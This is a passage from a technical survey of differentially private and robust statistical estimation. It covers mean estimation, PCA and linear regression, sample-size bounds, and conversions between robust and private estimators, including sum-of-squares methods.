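The third setting had 10 percent false points in 10 dimensions and varied ε. PRIME was more accurate than the undefended estimator at large ε, but below about 0.05 the privacy noise began to dominate its error. This happened to the undefended estimator only at a smaller ε, because it does not use part of its privacy allowance for filtering. PRIME therefore loses its advantage when ε is small. It also did worse in another test when n was small. Liu and colleagues advise analysts in that position to collect more data or give up filtering.

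These experiments confirm that PRIME resists a simple cluster, but they are weak evidence that it is useful at ordinary privacy levels. With ε = 20, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. A δ of 0.01 would permit an algorithm that published each record in full with 1 percent probability, exposing about 10,000 people in a dataset of a million. Only the third setting included meaningful values of ε, and it had just 10 dimensions.

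The third setting also gives a rough idea of how large the constants are. Without constants and logarithms, the formula predicts that noise will start to dominate at ε = d^1.5/(αn), or about 0.0003. Noise actually started to dominate at about 0.05, some 160 times higher. If the same factor applied to the example with d = 1,000, the privacy term would be about 100 million samples instead of 632,000.

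### Closing the √d gap

The extra √d turned out to be avoidable. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, a work that dates from 2022, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. It achieves an error of ξ, plus a term of order α up to logarithmic factors, with about

n ≈ d/ξ² + d/(εξ) + log(1/δ)/ε

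samples. For d = 1,000, ξ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−6, this comes to about 120,000, of which the last term contributes only 28. The algorithm is as robust as PRIME, up to logarithmic factors, and its failure probability can be as small as e^−d at no extra cost in samples. It avoids private principal component analysis by converting a different kind of robust estimator into a private one.

Hopkins and colleagues also gave a version with pure privacy, which PRIME does not offer. That version requires the analyst to know a ball of radius R that contains the mean, and replaces the last term with d·log(R)/ε. *Private Statistical Estimation via Truncation* (2025) later gave a similar bound by a different method, but with d multiplied by log(1/δ). Other researchers have continued to work on the problem, as in *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (2026).

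*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* includes a fast private and robust algorithm for Gaussian data with unknown covariance. To achieve a small Mahalanobis error, it needs about d²/ξ² + d/(εξ) + log(1/δ)/ε samples, whereas HPTR's first term is d/ξ². *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives evidence that fast private algorithms cannot fully avoid this gap. If one used substantially fewer than d² samples, its sample requirement would have to include a term in log(1/δ) or in the failure probability that grows as a power of d.

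### Principal component analysis

Oh's group also removed a factor of √d from private principal component analysis, for clean data. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *DP-PCA*, measured error by the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions of greatest variance. For Gaussian data with a clear gap between the two largest variances, their algorithm's error is about

√(d/n) + d/(εn),

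compared with √(d/n) + d^1.5/(εn) for earlier fast methods. With d = 1,000, a million samples and ε = 0.5, the privacy part falls from about 0.063 to 0.002, well below the sampling error of 0.032.

DP-PCA adapts Oja's method, which starts from a random direction and pulls it towards each data point in turn. Clipping each pull and adding noise makes the method private, but because it takes one noisy step per record, the analysis requires a very small ε, around 0.005 for a million records and δ = 10^−6. DP-PCA instead averages the pulls over large batches and takes only about (log n)² steps.

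DP-PCA also adds less noise at each step. Clipping by length adds noise in proportion to the length of the pulls, even when all the pulls in a batch are nearly identical. DP-PCA first privately estimates how much the pulls differ from one another and scales the noise to that estimate, so the noise shrinks as the data become less random.

The guarantee requires Gaussian-like tails, and Liu and colleagues proved that without them privacy can add much more error. It also requires the number of samples to grow as e^(g²), where g is the largest variance divided by its gap to the second largest. This factor is about 55 when the second variance is half the first (g = 2), and about 7 × 10^10 when it is four-fifths of the first (g = 5). Running the algorithm for a different number of steps avoids this requirement but adds a term to the error.

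DP-PCA is not robust. The DP-PCA paper says that the methods in PRIME would give a fast, robust version, but it would need too many samples, and the paper leaves an optimal version as an open problem. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) has since given a method that is both robust and private. As the number of records n grows, its error does not vanish if the corrupted fraction stays fixed, but it does if the fraction shrinks as 1/√n, which allows 1,000 corrupted records in a million.

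### Linear regression

The difficulty in fast private regression was its dependence on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression*, reduced this dependence from κ to √κ in the main privacy term. Their algorithm improves a candidate β̂ by gradient descent. At each step, it clips each record's contribution, which is the input x times the prediction error ⟨x, β̂⟩ − y, then averages the contributions and adds noise. The algorithm takes about κ steps, and dividing ε among them produces the factor of √κ.

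Oh and his co-authors also made the method robust to false labels (the values of y). The algorithm clips the input and the prediction error separately, because an adversary could stay below a limit on their product by choosing records with very small inputs and giving them huge prediction errors. It sets the limit on the error from a private trimmed mean of the squared errors. This defence fails if the adversary also controls the inputs, since false records whose inputs all point the same way can bias the average.

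In tests on clean data with 10 dimensions and ε = 1, the new method beat the best earlier gradient method in almost all settings. A simpler approach, which adds noise to the covariance matrix and to the products of inputs and labels, did slightly better except when the labels had little noise.

*Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024), which Oh co-wrote, removed κ altogether. Its algorithm looks for weights on the records that make ordinary least squares stable, meaning that no record has an extreme input or a large prediction error. It uses propose-test-release to check that the data are close enough to a stable dataset, then releases the weighted solution with Gaussian noise. On data without outliers, the output is the ordinary least-squares answer plus a little noise. For moderate ε, the running time is close to that of least squares. The accuracy guarantee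 covers sub-Gaussian inputs and noise but not corrupted data.

The table compares these two algorithms with the one in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*. L is log(1/δ), and ξ is the prediction error relative to the noise. The example uses d = 1,000, ξ = 0.1, ε = 0.5, δ = 10^−6 and κ = 100, and ignores constants and other logarithms.

| Algorithm | Samples that suffice | Example | Corruption it withstands |
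|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | d/ξ² + √κ·dL/(εξ) | 2.9 million | Labels only |
| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | d/ξ² + d√L/(εξ) + dL²/ε² | 0.94 million | None stated |
| *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* | d²/ξ² + d/(εξ) + L/ε | 100 million | Inputs and labels |

HPTR would need about 120,000 samples for the same example, but it runs in exponential time. Most of the 2024 figure comes from the term dL²/ε², which does not shrink when the analyst accepts a larger error. The constants are also large. As written, the 2024 algorithm stops without an answer if its limit on the influence of any one input exceeds 1/(96k), where k is about 366 for these privacy parameters. The average influence is d/n, so the algorithm needs at least 35 million samples when d = 1,000.

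The 2025 algorithm is the only one of the three that withstands the full corruption model, and it also has a version with pure privacy. It assumes Gaussian inputs. It is "sample-optimal" only among fast algorithms, since HPTR needs only d/ξ² in the first term. A private algorithm whose failure probability and δ are both exponentially small in n is automatically robust, and known lower bounds indicate that fast robust regression needs about d² samples. This argument does not apply to the 2024 algorithm at an ordinary δ, so that algorithm can use fewer samples.

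## Converting robust estimators into private ones, and the reverse

The 2021 paper left open how privacy and robustness are related in general. HPTR partly answered this with a recipe that covers several problems. But Asi and colleagues point out that its analysis relies on specific properties of each problem, so every new application needs a new proof. Two older methods, propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity, can start from any robust estimator, but Asi and colleagues say the resulting error is too large by a factor of about 1/ε, which is ten when ε = 0.1.

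Asi et al. and Hopkins et al. independently found a conversion that avoids both problems. It is "black-box", meaning that the proof uses only the robust estimator's error guarantee. Another result converts private estimators into robust ones, and together the two results imply that private and robust estimation are equally hard in low dimensions.

### The conversion

Let err(α) be the largest error a robust estimator makes when an adversary corrupts a fraction α of a well-behaved dataset. The analyst picks a corruption level α₀ at which this error is half the target, so that 2·err(α₀) = ξ. The score of a candidate answer θ is the smallest number of records one must change to make the robust estimator output a value within err(α₀) of θ. The conversion then draws an answer by the exponential mechanism, with

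probability of θ proportional to exp(−ε·score(θ)/2).

If the robust estimator is the median, moving its output to θ requires changing about as many records as lie between the median and θ. The score is then essentially the same as in the earlier example of choosing a median at random.

To prove privacy, suppose that changing k records of S brings the estimator's output close to θ. Changing at most k + 1 records of a neighbouring dataset then does the same, because one can first undo the difference between the two datasets. The score therefore has sensitivity 1 on every dataset. HPTR, by contrast, needs a safety test because its score has low sensitivity only near well-behaved data.

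Asi and colleagues trace this score to a 2013 method for genomic data. Hilal Asi and John Duchi studied its accuracy in 2020. The new result was that robustness alone guarantees accuracy.

### Why robustness is enough

If a candidate has a score of αn, then by definition some dataset that differs from the real one in αn records gives an estimate within err(α₀) of the candidate. Because the estimator is robust, that estimate is also within err(α) of the truth. The candidate is therefore within 2·err(α) of the truth whenever α ≥ α₀.

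Poor candidates could still win by outnumbering good ones, so the proof compares volumes, as HPTR's does. Let p be the number of parameters, which is d for a mean and about d² for a covariance matrix. Every candidate within err(α₀) of the estimator's actual output has a score of 0, and these candidates fill a ball of radius err(α₀). The candidates with a score of αn fit in a ball of radius 2·err(α), whose volume is larger by a factor of (2·err(α)/err(α₀))^p. But each of them has a density lower by a factor of exp(−εαn/2). The second factor outweighs the first at every level of α, with failure probability ζ, once

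n ≥ C · max over α from α₀ to 1 of [p·log(2·err(α)/err(α₀)) + log(1/ζ)] / (αε),

where C is a constant and a smaller logarithmic term is left out. The draw then has a score of at most α₀n and lands within ξ of the truth.

The more robust the estimator, the more slowly err(α) grows and the fewer samples privacy requires. Hopkins and colleagues note that a similar proof works when the dataset already contains false records, so the private estimator is also robust.

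### The Gaussian mean

For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and α below 1/2, a good robust estimator with at least (d + log(1/ζ))/ξ² samples has an error of order ξ + α with probability at least 1 − ζ. When α exceeds 1/2, no estimator is accurate, because the false records can outnumber the genuine ones. The analyst must therefore know a ball of radius R that contains the mean and restrict the estimator's output to it, which keeps err(α) at order R even in the worst case.

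Two values of α determine the maximum in the sample bound. Near α = ξ, the ratio of errors is a constant, which gives a requirement of (d + log(1/ζ))/(ξε). At α = 1, the ratio is about R/ξ, which gives d·log(R)/ε if we ignore the logarithm of 1/ξ. The total is

n ≈ (d + log(1/ζ))/ξ² + (d + log(1/ζ))/(ξε) + d·log(R)/ε.

With d = 1,000, ξ = 0.1, ε = 0.5, R = 1,000 and a typical ζ, the three terms are about 100,000, 20,000 and 14,000. Raising R to a million only doubles the last term, so the initial guess at the mean's location can be very loose.

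Asi and colleagues state the result as an exchange rate between privacy and corruption. The private error is at most 4·err(α) at

α = 2(d·log(R/r + 1) + log(1/ζ))/(nε),

where r is the distance that counts as "near" in the score. With R/r = 10,000 and the same d and ε, this corresponds to about 37,000 false records, or 3.7 percent of a dataset of a million. An analyst who has an estimator that can withstand that many therefore also has a private one of similar accuracy.

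The conversion gives pure differential privacy, which HPTR cannot give because of its cutoff. Asi and colleagues used the conversion to obtain what they describe as the first optimal pure-private algorithms for Gaussian linear regression and for principal component analysis of sub-Gaussian data.

### Doing without a known range

Pure privacy is impossible without a bound R, since the exponential mechanism needs a bounded set of candidates. Approximate privacy is still possible, but Hopkins and colleagues require the estimator to have worst-case robustness, which must hold on every dataset, not only well-behaved ones. The estimator may reject a dataset, but if it accepts one, changing up to a fraction α* of the records must either make it reject or move its output by at most err(α*). Simple adaptations of standard robust estimators of means and covariances meet this condition.

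Their algorithm first finds T, the lowest score of any candidate. If T is below 0.1α*n, the algorithm always answers. Above that level, the probability of answering is multiplied by e^(−ε) each time T rises by one record, until it reaches δ and then drops to zero. If the algorithm answers, it draws only from candidates with scores below 0.3α*n. Worst-case robustness confines these candidates to a ball, which takes the place of R.

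The gradual fall from 1 to δ takes log(1/δ)/ε records and has to fit between 0.1α*n and 0.2α*n. Since α* is a constant, this adds about log(1/δ)/ε to the sample size. HPTR's safety margin is also about log(1/δ)/ε records, but it has to fit within about a fraction ξ of the data, so HPTR's term is log(1/δ)/(ξε). For ξ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−6, the terms are 28 and 276. Both are small compared with the 120,000 samples that the rest of the bound requires when d = 1,000, so the difference matters only when δ is extremely small.

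Asi and colleagues' version for approximate privacy works with any robust estimator, without the worst-case condition. It uses propose-test-release to check that the estimator is stable around the given dataset, and its guarantee includes the larger log(1/δ) term, as HPTR's does.

### From privacy to robustness

Dwork and Lei had already observed that a private algorithm is robust to a few changed records. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, worked out when this extends to a constant fraction of the data. Suppose a pure-private algorithm misses its target error with probability ζ on clean data. Applying the definition of privacy k times to the event "the error is too large" shows that, after an adversary changes k records, the probability of failure is at most

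e^(εk)·ζ.

The bound is informative only when k is below log(1/ζ)/ε. The table shows how many false records an algorithm can provably withstand while keeping its failure probability below 10 percent, with n = 20,000 and ε = 0.1.

| Failure probability on clean data | False records withstood | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 0.12% |
| 10^−6 | 115 | 0.58% |
| 10^−12 | 253 | 1.3% |
| 4 × 10^−45 | 1,000 | 5% |

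Here, a failure probability of one in a million, though small enough for most purposes, protects against corruption of only about half a percent of the data. For a fixed ε and a fixed corrupted fraction, ζ must shrink exponentially as n grows.

Running the algorithm several times and combining the answers, the usual way to lower a randomised algorithm's failure probability, does not help here because each run adds to the privacy loss. Ten runs lower ζ to roughly its tenth power but also multiply ε by ten, so log(1/ζ)/ε stays about the same.

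Under approximate privacy, the bound becomes e^(εk)·(ζ + kδ), so δ must also be tiny. To withstand the 1,000 false records in the last row, δ would have to be below about 4 × 10^−48. PRIME has an ordinary δ and an accuracy guarantee that holds with probability 0.9, so its robustness can't usefully be derived from this argument and has to come from filtering.

However, statistically optimal private estimators often have tiny failure probabilities. The sample bound for the Gaussian mean adds log(1/ζ) to d, so a failure probability of e^−1000 at most doubles the required sample size when d = 1,000. In the example above, n rises from about 134,000 to 254,000. Ignoring constants, the estimator then tolerates 1,900 false records, about 0.75 percent of the data, with a failure probability of at most e^−50. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that Brown and colleagues' private mean estimator, which has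 a high success probability, can gain robustness this way.

The result also turns lower bounds for robust algorithms into lower bounds for private ones. Testing whether a Gaussian's covariance is I or far from I ordinarily takes about d samples, but it takes about d² if an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of them. A private test whose failure probability is small enough to make it robust therefore also needs about d² samples, which for d = 1,000 means about a million rather than a thousand.

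A similar argument applies to running time. Suppose only s of the d coordinates of a mean are nonzero. Exponential-time algorithms can estimate it privately and robustly with about s·log d samples. Fast robust algorithms need about s², assuming a variant of the planted clique conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Under the same assumption, fast private algorithms with sufficiently small failure probabilities also need about s² samples.

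### Where the equivalence holds

For a single unknown number, the two conversions meet. Asi and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best possible error under ε-privacy equals the best possible error under corruption of a fraction

α of order log(n)/(nε),

up to constant factors. The unknown must lie in a bounded range, and the failure probabilities on the two sides are powers of 1/n that may differ. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, log(n)/ε is about 92 records, so estimating a number privately is about as hard as estimating it when 0.9 percent of the records are false.

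The logarithm appears for a different reason in each direction. In the conversion from robust to private, the corruption level in the exchange rate contains log(R/r) and log(1/ζ), which are both of order log n when r and ζ are powers of 1/n. In the reverse direction, a private algorithm whose failure probability is a power of 1/n withstands about log(n)/ε changed records.

In one dimension, the conversion can always produce an optimal private estimator if it starts from the right robust one. Using the proof to design an algorithm would be circular, because the robust estimator it uses is already an optimal private algorithm. But the proof shows that the conversion loses only a constant factor.

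In d dimensions, the two conversions no longer match. Making a robust estimator private requires one that withstands about d·log(R)/ε false records, but a private algorithm with an ordinary failure probability is guaranteed to withstand only about log(n)/ε. Asi and colleagues' general theorem therefore allows the private and robust errors to differ by a factor of about d. If the failure probability is e^−d, the private algorithm is guaranteed to withstand about d/ε false records, which closes most of the gap. This fits Hopkins and colleagues' conclusion that the results "hint at a potential equivalence" for well-behaved problems.

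The conversion can also be wasteful when the error is the largest mistake in any single coordinate. Its sample bound for a Gaussian mean then has a privacy term of d/(ξε), apart from the term for R. The volume argument assumes that candidates with a score of αn may fill a cube of side about err(α). But an adversary who controls a fraction α of the records can move a good estimate by a total distance of only about α, which confines the candidates to a ball with a far smaller volume. Using this fact, Hopkins and colleagues reduced the term to

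d^(2/3)/(ξε^(2/3)) + √d/(ξε).

For d = 1,000, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, it falls from 20,000 to about 2,200. The improved proof is no longer black-box because it depends on a particular robust estimator.

### Making the conversion fast

The conversion is generally slow even if the robust estimator is fast, because computing one score means searching over all datasets near the real one. Asi and colleagues left open whether a fully general conversion could preserve the estimator's speed. Hopkins and colleagues found a fast version for robust estimators built with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard system of polynomial equations with a convex optimisation problem.

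To score a candidate, they introduce a variable wᵢ for each record xᵢ and another variable xᵢ′ for its possible replacement. The equation wᵢ² = wᵢ forces wᵢ to be 0 or 1, and wᵢxᵢ = wᵢxᵢ′ keeps records with wᵢ = 1 unchanged. Requiring the wᵢ to add up to n − t limits the changes to t records. Further constraints require the new dataset to resemble a clean sample whose mean is near the candidate.

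Solving these equations exactly is hard, so the algorithm solves the relaxed problem and uses the smallest feasible t as the score. The relaxed score still has low sensitivity and is still accurate, because the proof that the robust estimator works uses only steps that remain valid under the relaxation.

The candidates with a relaxed score of at most t form a convex set, and fast algorithms exist for estimating the volume of such sets and sampling from them. The method can therefore choose a score level at random, weighted by volume, and then a random point within it. This approach produced the polynomial-time mean estimator that closed PRIME's √d gap. The method works only where a robust estimator has a suitable sum-of-squares proof, and finding that proof can be the main difficulty.

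### How far an accurate estimator must move

The score depends on how far a robust estimate moves from its value on the clean data, while ordinary robustness theorems bound its distance from the true value. These distances can differ greatly. In a Gaussian sample of 10,000 records, for example, the median is typically about 0.01 from the true mean, but changing one record moves it by only about 0.0001.

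Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, asked how small this movement can be for an estimator of a Gaussian mean that has the optimal error of √(d/n) on clean data. They proved that an adversary who changes a fraction α of the records can move it, for some value of the mean, by at least order

α + √(αd/n).

For most values of α, the first term follows from comparing two Gaussians whose means differ by α. One can pair samples from the two so that the samples in each pair differ in at most αn records, and an accurate estimator must give answers about α apart for them.

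The second term arises even if the adversary only swaps some honest records for fresh honest ones. An accurate estimator must have variance of order d/n for some value of the mean. If we split the sample into 1/α blocks and replace one block at a time, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds this variance by half the sum of the average squared changes in the estimate. Replacing at least one of the blocks must therefore cause an average squared change of order αd/n.

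With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, both terms equal 0.01, so the minimum movement is about 0.02. Ordinary robustness guarantees only that the movement is at most about 0.11. When a single record changes, the second term is √d/n, so no estimator with optimal accuracy can avoid a sensitivity of √d/n in its whole-point estimate. HPTR avoids this problem by working in one direction at a time.

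An exponential-time estimator matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best fast estimator that Iverson and colleagues report moves by up to α + √(α√(d/n)), or about 0.04 in the example. Whether a fast estimator can do better remains an open question.

### Using both directions

The exponential-time estimator comes from Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*. In Bayesian estimation, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown mean, called a prior, and updates it using the data. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ² centred at zero, the best estimate without privacy is

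(x₁ + … + xₙ)/(n + 1/σ²),

which is the ordinary average pulled slightly towards zero.

Chen and colleagues approximate this estimate privately by applying Hopkins and colleagues' conversion. They need a robust estimator that recovers the average of the original honest records from the corrupted dataset, not only the mean of the distribution. Ordinary robust estimators may be off by the sampling error √(d/n), which would be as large as the error of the Bayesian estimate.

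Their fast robust estimator has an error of about α + √(α√(d/n)), ignoring logarithms. Substituting α = d/(εn), the level at which the conversion operates, gives the error that privacy adds:

d/(εn) + d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)).

An exponential-time version adds only the first term. With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.045. Both are below the sampling error of 0.1.

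Chen and colleagues use Georgiev and Hopkins's result to argue that fast algorithms cannot avoid the second term. They first give evidence that no fast algorithm can recover the honest average more accurately under corruption. A private algorithm with a failure probability near e^−d would be robust, so it would face the same limit. The evidence covers algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which include many known methods but not every possible one. The limit applies only to private algorithms with very high success probabilities, so fast algorithms that fail more often might avoid it.

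Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, follow a similar plan for data in which each person contributes m samples. The aim is to learn the probabilities of K possible values while hiding any one person's entire contribution. A new sum-of-squares robust estimator, put through the conversion, gives the first fast pure-private algorithm that needs close to the optimal number of people,

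n ≈ K/(ξ²m) + K/(ξ√m·ε) + K/ε.

For K = 1,000, m = 100, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 5,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kamath and colleagues also prove that a broad class of fast robust algorithms must have error √log(1/α) times the statistical optimum when m is large enough. If that limit holds for all fast robust algorithms, then by the reverse conversion, private algorithms that succeed with very high probability should have a similar factor in their privacy term. The algorithm of Kamath and colleagues has such a factor in its privacy term.
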